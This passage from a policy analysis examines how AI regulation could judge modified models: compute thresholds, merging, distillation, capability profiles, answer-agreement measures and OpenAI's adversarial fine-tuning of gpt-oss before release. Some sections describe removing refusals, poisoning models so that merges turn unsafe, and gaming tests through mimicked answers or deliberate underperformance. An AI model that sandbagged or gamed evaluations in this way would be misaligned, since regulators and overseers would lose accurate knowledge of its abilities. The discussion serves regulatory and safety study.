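| Coding task vector | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two models | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Base plus both task vectors (λ = 1) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging keeps half of each of the first two changes, while adding the task vectors keeps them in full. The two fine-tunes changed the third weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so both methods return it to its original value. Across billions of weights, this kind of interference can make the merged model lose part of a skill or part of its safety training.

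Averaging four models of 32 billion parameters takes four multiplications and three additions per weight, or 2.2 × 10^11 operations in total. That is less than a ten-trillionth of the compute used to train one such model.

### What merged models gain and lose

A merged model can combine skills that none of its parent models has together. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two maths models, and the result solved considerably more maths problems written in Japanese than any of the three. Sakana chose how to merge them by automatically testing many candidate merges, which took far more compute than the final merge did. That compute was used mostly to run models, not to train them.

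The evidence on safety is mixed. The most recent result is reassuring. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialised versions of Meta's Llama 2 in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models still complied with practically none of a standard set of harmful requests. This suggests that ordinary merging of related models that refuse harmful requests need not weaken those refusals. But Llama 2 is an old model, and the test used plain requests, without any attempt to get around the refusals.

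A merged model can be unsafe even when its parents behave safely. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that someone can deliberately prepare a model that behaves safely alone but makes a merged model unsafe. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), unsafe behaviour that none of the parents had can also emerge unintentionally, and nobody can test every input to rule it out.

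*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studied a milder case, merging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen with their base models. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the base model grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, which is at least as unsafe.

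That argument works reasonably well for a merge between a model and its own public base, but not for a merge of several fine-tunes that each have skills the base lacks. A model that combines one parent's chemistry skills with another's ability to plan long tasks may be more dangerous than anything previously available.

### A merge with four parents

Suppose four unconnected people each fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B for a different purpose (chemistry, coding, long-term planning and Japanese) and publish their models. A fifth person averages the weights of the four models on a home computer and uploads the result. The merged model turns out to have a dangerous ability that none of the four had.

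If the fine-tunes were ordinary, none of the five people comes near the one-third criterion. It is unclear which of the four earlier models is the original model for the fifth person, but this makes no practical difference because the merge used almost no compute. Adding up the components' compute, as the EU does for merged models, would not identify a provider either. On the one-third criterion alone, Alibaba is the only provider, for the base model.

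The four fine-tuners are poor candidates for responsibility. They could not have tested for the merge in advance, because a base model with 100 fine-tunes has 4,950 possible pairs and 3.9 million possible sets of four. Alibaba is even further removed from the result. A fine-tuner who deliberately prepared a model to make merges unsafe would be an exception and should answer for the harm. In that case, the person who did the merging may be one of the victims.

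This leaves the fifth person, who performed the merge. They chose the parent models and are the only one sure to know that the combination exists. Under the EU's underlying test of significant change, they could become a provider despite using no training compute. Running the merged model on 10,000 test questions, at 5,000 tokens each, would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is around 14 million times the compute used for the merge, but it would probably still cost less than $100. A duty to run standard automated tests before publishing is therefore not unreasonable, even for a hobbyist. It would be unreasonable to require an expert assessment of chemical or biological risks, and the person doing the merge may have four sets of thin documentation to work from.

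Regulators have given merging little specific attention. Pacchiardi and colleagues omit merging from their list of alterations that can change a model's behaviour, although they do not present the list as exhaustive.

### Compute and results compared

The table compares these cases with Composer 2 and also includes a fine-tune that made a model worse. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, and the model's score on school maths fell from 69.7 to 46.6. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass over them would be less than a millionth of Llama's original training.

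| Modification | Compute as a share of the base model's | Change in capability | One-third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 300% | CursorBench: 36.0 to 61.3 | Met |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.05–0.07% | AIME 2024: about 27 to 72.6 | Not met, by a factor of 500–700 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.06–0.09% | AIME 2024: 70.0 afterwards; DeepSeek gave no earlier score | Not met, by a factor of 400–600 |
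| Ten hours of training by agents | 0.002–0.015% | Average of seven tests: 7.5 to 39.0 | Not met, by a factor of 2,000–20,000 |
| s1 | 0.0001–0.0003% | AIME 2024: 26.7 to 50.0 | Not met, by a factor of over 100,000 |
| Llama 8B on Alpaca | Under 0.0001% per pass | GSM8K: 69.7 to 46.6 | Not met, by a factor of about 500,000 |
| Merge of four 32B models | Practically zero | Depends on the parents | Not met, by a factor of trillions |

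The scores come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare. But in these cases compute is a poor predictor of which modifications change a model's performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that regulators would need experiments to establish any link between measures such as compute and changes in behaviour.

### Whether the ability was already there

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the ability to do competition maths was "already present" in their base model, because it had seen so much reasoning during pre-training, and that $21 of training on 1,000 examples merely activated it. If so, the original provider has a stronger claim to be the source of the ability than the modifier, who only revealed it. A compute trigger would also look more sensible, because the modifications it ignores would add little of their own.

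*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, and as creating one if it extends what the model can do. According to the paper, neither a higher score nor the training method shows which of the two happened.

Two results suggest that fine-tuning can elicit abilities a model already has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91% on school maths. Because 26 bytes is too little to hold a maths course, the ability must have been in the model already. Only about 54% of the worked solutions in the s1 training set were correct, so a model that improves by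 training on them is probably learning a way of working rather than facts.

But the 13-parameter result depends on the base model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) repeated the method on several model families. With four or fewer trained parameters, the method still produced much of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B, but it moved the scores of comparable Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points. Latent ability therefore varies between models, and a law could not presume that all of them have it.

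A more direct test is the one Cursor used, which compares single and repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, while a model that cannot solve it stays at zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with up to 256 attempts, and concluded that reinforcement learning did not extend what the base model could already solve. DeepSeek's R1-distilled version of the same model did better than the base at every number of attempts, so distillation had extended what the model could solve.

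Researchers disagree about what distillation adds. The same paper credits new patterns of reasoning learned from the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled model with its own student, trained only on questions that the base model could already sometimes answer, and concluded that the crucial ingredient was new knowledge. On either account, distillation added something the base model lacked. DeepSeek's own comparison is consistent with this. From the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, large-scale reinforcement learning produced a score of 47.0 on AIME 2024, and distillation produced 72.6.

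The limit on reinforcement learning is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training examples come in a suitable order, and Cursor's results for Composer 2 support this. The many-attempts test also overstates base models' ability when it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

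The latent-ability argument is therefore fairly strong for small adjustments by reinforcement learning, at least on Qwen models, and weak for distillation on the scale of R1. The s1 model falls in between. Its training set was tiny, but replacing the teacher nearly doubled its score on AIME 2025, which would be surprising if the examples only activated an existing skill.

Distillation also involves a third party, the provider of the teacher model. For s1, Alibaba made the base model, Google's model generated the reasoning, and a team of mostly academic researchers did the training. If the new ability came from the teacher, Alibaba bears little responsibility for it as the original provider. Google is not obviously responsible either, because it supplied the text without knowing how it would be used, and it was the team, as the modifier, that chose to combine the two.

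Even if an ability was latent in the original model, the original provider is not necessarily responsible for it. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before the release of the Gemini model that generated s1's training examples, so Alibaba could not have tested for the effects of that recipe. It could, however, have tried simpler methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that gained about 15 percentage points when its developer allowed it more steps per question, because the limit had been cutting it off. The guide recommends checking limits and instructions before paying for training. Original providers could reasonably be required to make such checks before release, which would reveal some latent abilities.

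A regulator would also struggle to apply an exemption for modifications that only elicit abilities the base model already has. Testing for those abilities by giving a 32-billion-parameter base model 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, at 5,000 tokens an attempt, takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, four times the compute used to train s1. The result would be weak evidence of whether the public faces a new risk, because, as with Composer 2, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability.

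### How narrow the gains are

A higher score on one benchmark may also reflect a narrow skill. The agents in the ten-hour experiments trained a separate model for each test, so no single model achieved all the results in that column of the table. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% at calling software functions, against 67% for Google's finished version. The agent had optimised for that one score, while Google had built a general assistant.

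Distillation can have broader effects. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored well in maths, science and programming, and s1 gained nearly eight points on PhD-level science after training on largely mathematical data. The Alpaca fine-tune, by contrast, shows that a brief modification can damage a skill nobody meant to change. A large enough loss could itself count as a significant change under the EU guidelines.

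A modification can make a model more dangerous even if it improves only one capability. For example, a model that got better only at designing toxins would pose a greater danger, though its average score across a broad set of tests would barely rise.

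## Testing whether a modified model behaves differently

A regulator who cannot infer a modification's effect from its compute can try to measure the effect directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how to do this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They ask when a modified model differs so much from the original that the AI Act should treat it as a new model. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released the study and five others on general-purpose models in October, three months after the Commission published the one-third criterion. The studies express their authors' views, not the Commission's.

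Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that no objective line separates a changed model from a new one. They suggest measuring how much behaviour has changed and letting policymakers decide where to draw the line. A tester can compare the original and modified models' answers question by question, or compare their capability profiles, which show how difficult a task each model can handle in several domains. Where testing takes too long or costs too much, a regulator could use proxies such as the amount of training data.

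### How a capability profile works

The profiles come from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues. The study uses a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as joint work with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of different abilities. A puzzle might need little searching through text but a lot of quantitative reasoning. The ratings start at 0 and have no upper limit. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of ADeLe covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and rates each on 18 dimensions.

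Burden and colleagues reduce these to four domains to limit the work:

- attention and search, or finding relevant information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions; and
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A model's ability in a domain is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model solves 70% of quantitative questions at level 3 and 40% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50% about two thirds of the way from level 3 to level 4, so its ability is roughly 3.7. If fine-tuning brings it to 65% at level 4 and 35% at level 5, its ability rises to 4.5. The tester leaves out any question that demands more of another domain than of the one under test, because a model might fail a maths question because the wording is hard to read.

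Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a level keeps its meaning when the questions change. Scoring 80% on a hard test shows more ability than scoring 80% on an easy one, and strong models soon reach the top of any fixed test. Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that one person in 10^*l* could solve a task at level *l*. Each step up would then mean solving tasks that only a tenth as many people can solve. Confirming the upper levels directly would take too many volunteers to be practical, about 100,000 for level 5, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

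The study tested 15 models. Averaged over the four domains, Meta's Llama models with 90 and 405 billion parameters scored 3.63 and 3.73, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.90. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 scored 4.40, and OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33. The study has no score for the Qwen model before distillation, so its results don't show how much distillation changed the profile.

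### Two ways to measure the distance

With profiles for the original and the modified model, the tester needs a rule for combining the differences into one number. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two such rules. If C_o,i is the original model's ability in domain *i* and C_a,i is the altered model's, then

L1 distance = |C_o,1 − C_a,1| + |C_o,2 − C_a,2| + … + |C_o,n − C_a,n|

L-infinity distance = the largest single |C_o,i − C_a,i|

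L1 adds up all the changes, while L-infinity keeps only the biggest.

| What the modification does | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one domain by 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises four domains by 0.5 each | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raises one domain by 1 and lowers another by 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharply improves an ability that no domain covers | About 0 | About 0 |

The choice between L1 and L-infinity matters most when a modification improves a single dangerous ability. On the human scale, a model that rises by 2 in one domain might go from solving problems that one person in 1,000 can solve to solving problems that one in 100,000 can solve. After a rise of 0.5, it would solve problems that about a third as many people can solve as before. L1 adds up the changes across domains, so a rise of 2 in one domain counts the same as rises of 0.5 in four domains, and any L1 threshold that exempts the four smaller rises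 also exempts the large one. L-infinity uses only the largest change, so a threshold of 1.5 would cover the large rise and exempt the smaller ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that L-infinity is useful for checking that no single ability has changed too much, but they recommend L1. It includes the changes in every domain, and when several modifications push a model in the same direction, their L1 distances add up to the total distance from the base. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn. The first two each raise its quantitative reasoning by 0.5, and the third raises its comprehension by 0.5. Each step measures 0.5 by either metric, but the final model's distance from the base is 1.5 by L1, the sum of the three steps, and only 1.0 by L-infinity.

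This addresses a gap in the one-third criterion, which has no rule for adding up modifications by different companies. With L1, a regulator could see that the whole chain had moved the model by 1.5 and that each company had contributed a third of that. The sum matches the total change only if later modifications do not undo earlier ones. If the second company had lowered quantitative reasoning by 0.5, the first two steps would add up to 1.0 even though the model had returned to its original position.

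In practice, differences seem to accumulate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with their parents and grandparents and found that their outputs became less similar with each generation. A regulator who compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would therefore underestimate how far the latest model had moved from the original base model.

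Neither distance detects a change in something the profile doesn't measure. Designing toxins requires specialised chemical knowledge, which none of the four domains measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only "a minor decrease in sensitivity" from using four domains instead of the full list. That is plausible for broad changes but much less plausible for changes in dangerous knowledge. ADeLe's other dimensions include subject knowledge, but a score for a whole field could still hide an improvement on one hazardous topic.

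Both rules also use absolute differences, so a fine-tune that worsens a model's maths counts as much as one that improves it by the same amount. That makes sense for the study's question, which is whether a modified model is new. A legislator more concerned about danger could count only the increases.

### Comparing models answer by answer

Two models can have identical profiles and still disagree about many questions. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues turn to CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced for multiple-choice questions. Its formula is

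CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. To compute it, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds the products for each question, and averages the sums over all questions. The result is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has *k* options, then

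c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The adjustment is necessary because accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

Take 100 questions with four options each, and two models that each answer 80 correctly with full confidence. Both are right on 70 questions. They give the same wrong answer on 5 and disagree on the remaining 25, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.653, and

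CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, 1 means they always choose the same option with certainty, and a negative score means they agree less than chance would predict. In the example, a modification that left accuracy at exactly 80% would still have changed the model's answers to a quarter of the questions.

Goel and colleagues found that this kind of similarity affects how language models grade other models' answers. All nine models they used as graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as evidence that CAPA reflects more than superficial differences in answers. They suggest that a regulator could treat a modified model as new if its CAPA score with the original falls below a fixed threshold.

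A fixed threshold would be hard to apply, however, because an uncertain model can score poorly even against itself. If a model gives 70% to the correct option on every question and 10% to each of the other three, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0 although the models are identical. A regulator would have to compare the original with itself first and judge the modified model against that score. Alternatively, it could count only each model's chosen answer, which gives identical models a score of 1, but Goel and colleagues found this version less informative.

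Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Two strong models from different companies may therefore have a similarity score well above 0, so a high score does not prove that a modification was minor. The test also needs a reference score from models developed by different companies.

### Why the study prefers profiles

Profiles and answer-by-answer comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about how much a model has changed. If a modified model gives the same answers as before up to level 3 but becomes much better at level 4, its profile changes a lot while most of its answers stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe the choice between the two methods as a value judgement about which changes should matter.

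They choose profiles mainly because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. CAPA's result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, and covering a wide range of tasks would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Profiles depend less on the particular questions and better predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. Burden and colleagues report that predictors trained on ADeLe results usually score at least 0.85 on a standard accuracy measure. At that score, the predictor gives a question the model gets right a higher chance of success than one it gets wrong at least 85% of the time.

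Using these tests is also practical because Burden and colleagues designed them to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, so one round of testing could answer both questions. This could help with Composer 2, for example, because Cursor's claim that the model's knowledge is limited to code is relevant to whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply.

This choice means that profiles, by design, do not register a model that improves at only a few specific tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing answers in selected domains if narrow changes matter. Ignoring narrow changes is reasonable for a law about new products, but it is a serious weakness for a law about dangerous abilities. A regulator could use profiles to decide whether a model is new and specialised tests to decide whether it is dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating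 Systemic Risks*, another study in the Joint Research Centre collection, similarly proposes a dual trigger that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks.

### Proxies and how to validate them

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome", so they also list quantities a modifier could report without running the model. A regulator could use each as an absolute figure or relative to the base model's size or training cost.

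| Modification | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Applies | Applies | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
| Distillation | Applies | Applies | The same, plus features of the teacher |
| Unlearning | Applies | Applies | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning | Applies | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
| Quantisation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Strength of the quantisation |

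The one-third criterion is a proxy of this kind, since it measures compute relative to the base model. To find out whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol with five steps:

1. Choose one modification method and list the quantities that describe it.
2. Plan experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several base models.
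4. Measure the distance between each original and modified profile.
5. If the quantities predict the distance well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the proxy.

For quantisation, they suggest compressing models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and testing each version on ADeLe. If the number of bits reliably predicted how far a model's profile moved, a regulator could, for example, exempt 8-bit versions without testing them. The protocol cannot cover every method, but they believe a few popular methods account for most modified models.

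The last step requires a threshold for profile distance, which Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set. They consider it a policy decision that should draw on data they don't have about how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. Leaving this decision to lawmakers is reasonable, but it means no regulator could apply the framework as it stands.

### What the 2026 evidence suggests about proxies

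No published study appears to have carried out the whole protocol. Fine-tuning four base models on three amounts and three types of data, with each combination run three times, would take 108 runs. At the scale of s1, each run would cost about $21, so the computing would cost only several thousand dollars, including testing.

Several 2026 papers test individual proxies or compare modification methods, and they suggest that no simple proxy will work everywhere. One possible proxy is the size of the change to the weights, but changes of the same size can have different effects. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) measured how far a model's predictions move for a given amount of change in its weights. Training in a common low-precision number format, without keeping a more precise copy of the weights, reduced this effect as much as sevenfold. In two reinforcement learning runs that *What Broke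 & Why* examined, no weight moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its group, so a rule that counted weights as changed only above that threshold would have counted none.

More elaborate measures can also mislead. Fine-tuning tends to change weights along relatively few directions, so a regulator might look for that pattern, but *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that the difference between two unrelated models scored almost the same (0.077) as a real fine-tune (0.080).

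*Who Built This Model?* (2026) tested a measure of how closely the main directions in two models' weights align. The measure stayed high after 8-bit quantisation and after a merge of two related maths models, but fell after 4-bit quantisation, heavier pruning and distillation. The fall after distillation is consistent with the large capability gains in DeepSeek's distilled models. But as a general proxy for changes in behaviour, the measure might class a merge as minor even if the merged model had a combination of skills that no single parent had.

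The same method can also affect large and small models differently. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes adapting a range of models to Wolof, a West African language. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters beat their base models on all 24 public Wolof tasks, and the 14-billion version did so on 23. Merging after supervised fine-tuning greatly helped the largest of these models but became unstable at 4 billion parameters and below. A proxy validated only on large models could therefore be wrong for small ones.

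The choice of method and base model seems to affect safety more than the amount of training does. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) studied low-compute fine-tuning techniques, including LoRA, on several base models. Safety stayed the same, got worse or improved depending on the combination of technique and base model, while training settings had limited influence. This is a problem for compute thresholds, which don't depend on the method.

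A simpler approach than testing, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes to Hacker and Holweg, is to sort modifications by type. They count minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. Such a list has the advantage that modifiers could apply it before starting work. But it would classify a technique the same way for every base model, even where the technique makes one model safer and another less safe. Someone would also still have to define "minor".

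### The case for testing the finished model

If proxies are unreliable, there is a stronger case for testing the modified model itself, because its behaviour determines what users can do with it. A capability test gives the same result whether the ability came from $20 million of further training, 1,000 well-chosen examples or a merge on a home computer. Splitting one large training run into several smaller ones does not change the result either.

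A tester also doesn't need the modifier's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), there is still no independent technical way to check that developers report accurate compute figures or disclose every relevant run. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can stay below a compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model or using more computation when the model answers. If the resulting model is more capable, a good test should show that regardless of the method used.

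This advantage is smaller when a rule depends on the amount of change, because the tester then also needs the base model. Cursor, for example, did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2. Tracing a model's origins could help. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* identifies a model's ancestors from outputs alone, so its method might work for models whose weights are secret. It could still distinguish related from unrelated models after two generations.

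Modifiers can also cheat on the tests. A company that wanted to avoid obligations could make its model look unchanged by training it to give the base model's answers to the published test questions. Burden and colleagues warn about deliberate underperformance, and about test questions leaking into training data and inflating scores. They recommend updating the questions regularly and testing in controlled settings with restricted access. Both precautions require someone other than the modifier to run the tests, or at least to hold the questions.

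### What testing costs

The computing for a standard test battery is cheap. If a 32-billion-parameter model writes 5,000 tokens for each of ADeLe's 16,108 questions, it uses about 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Under the usual assumptions, that costs about $11, or perhaps several times more, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. The original provider or a regulator could publish the base model's profile once, so that modifiers would only have to test their own models.

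An $11 test would have raised the $21 cost of training s1 by about half, but would have made no noticeable difference to the cost of Composer 2. For a small modifier, setting up and checking the test is likely to be harder than paying for it. Burden and colleagues call for fixed settings, rephrased versions of the questions and checks for leaked test material, all of which take time and some expertise. Tests of hazardous biology or hacking are even more demanding, and a standard battery does not replace them.

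The number of modified models makes testing harder. Testing each of the roughly 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at $11 apiece would cost about $2 million, which a large regulator could afford. The main constraint is examining the results. Even if the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit did nothing else, each person would have more than 4,700 derivatives to review. Researchers face the same problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found 2,688 derivatives of four small base models, but its main study of models in that size range covered only 14, including the originals.

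A regulator could start by testing the most downloaded models, which would greatly reduce the work and cover nearly all use. This approach would miss a dangerous model with few downloads, and a single malicious user might be enough to cause harm. A reasonable compromise would be to run automated tests on every model and examine unusual results more closely, provided the tests measure the right abilities.

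### Noise

Repeated tests of the same model give different scores, and L1 makes this worse by adding up every random difference as if it were a real change. If random error in each ability score has a standard deviation of 0.1, two tests of the same model would differ by about 0.11 per domain on average. The L1 distance would be about 0.45 over four domains and about 2 over all 18 ADeLe dimensions. For comparison, the average scores of Llama's 90- and 405-billion-parameter models imply a real L1 distance of at least 0.4. A regulator would therefore need to test the base model several times and set the threshold well above the differences that chance produces.

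Tests can be made sensitive to very small changes in a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) built 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models to evaluate methods for detecting changes. Some had gone through only one training step on a single example. A law based on significant change requires showing that a difference matters, which is much harder than detecting it.

Repeating a modification introduces more variation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the measured accuracy of one fine-tuned model does not describe the next model made with the same recipe. It suggests that providers of high-risk systems state an upper limit on how often retraining will produce a model below a given standard. Otherwise, a modifier who retrains every month might stay just below a threshold one month and exceed it the next without changing anything.

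The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems. The fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the initial model on one safety benchmark but more harmful on part of another. A law would therefore have to specify the benchmark as well as the test conditions.

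### When ability stays the same but behaviour changes

A capability profile records what a model can do, but a modifier may change only what the model tends to do. Removing a model's refusals, for example, leaves its reasoning and comprehension largely intact, so the profile distance might be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of propensities, or behavioural tendencies, but leave the details to future work.

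Later research supplies some of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how often a model shows each of several kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If *r* is the rate before and *r′* the rate after, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The shift is the increase in the rate of a behavior as a share of the largest possible increase. If a modifier raises a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 95%, the shift is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. A test like this would easily detect that a modifier had removed a model's refusals.

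The formula gives less weight to changes that start from a low rate. A ten-percentage-point rise from 2% to 12% gives a shift of 0.10, while one from 80% to 90% gives 0.50. A regulator might reasonably worry more about the first, because bad behaviour has become six times as common in a model that people had good reason to trust. The paper also reports the unadjusted differences, so a regulator could use either measure.

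A change in one tendency can matter a great deal in some settings. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a worked example in which fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. A patient with serious symptoms could be worse off after such a change even if the model's medical knowledge stayed the same. The paper lists the drop as evidence for deciding whether a high-risk system has undergone a substantial modification, but notes that the AI Act gives no numerical threshold.

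Compression can change tendencies too, which makes a blanket exemption for quantised models risky. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) took models that had acquired a preference for pandas during fine-tuning and compressed them to 4 bits with two methods. Both methods preserved over 99% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, but one strengthened the preference and the other weakened it. A tester who examined only the uncompressed model could misjudge a more serious tendency in the same way.

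### Results that arrive after the work

A capability test requires a finished model, so a company might pay for a modification before learning that it has become a provider and must write documentation or assess systemic risks. Large companies can plan for that possibility, but a small one might abandon the project or never start it.

The uncertainty is easier to accept if duties begin at release. A modifier who gets an unwelcome result can still decide not to publish, and the delay has not harmed the public. Testing partway through training would also give some warning. *TuneAhead* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well fine-tuning will work from a short trial run, using signs such as how far the weights have moved and how much performance on an unrelated task has dropped. The method is meant to help developers avoid wasted training, but a modifier could use a similar one to estimate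 the risk of crossing a legal threshold.

Regulators could also agree on acceptable results in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. If a later change follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer does not need to apply again. A modifier of a general-purpose model could likewise commit to keep its model's profile distance and rate of harmful answers within stated limits. It would still have to test each version but would know beforehand which results would bring new duties.

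## Testing open-weight models for what modification could unlock

Testing a modified model reveals a danger only after somebody has created it. A law could instead require the original provider to modify its own model as an attacker might and measure the result before publishing the weights, while it still controls every copy.

Testing an open-weight model only in the form the provider plans to release would not be enough. Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the model's refusals are little evidence of what other people could do with it. For a similar reason, a 2023 US definition of risky models included those that people could easily modify to become dangerous.

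### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that other developers had estimated harm from how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests. Their team at OpenAI took the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

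The team assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. It first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It then trained the model further in each field, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods, and let it use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the modified weights.

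To judge how much releasing gpt-oss would add to existing dangers, the team compared its modified version with models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used o3, a closed OpenAI model, as a reference point. OpenAI's internal safety rules define a "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 was presumably below it too.

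| Test of the modified gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
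| Four outside biology tests, averaged | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

A test of the released version can understate what a modified version can do. On the long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The modified version still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

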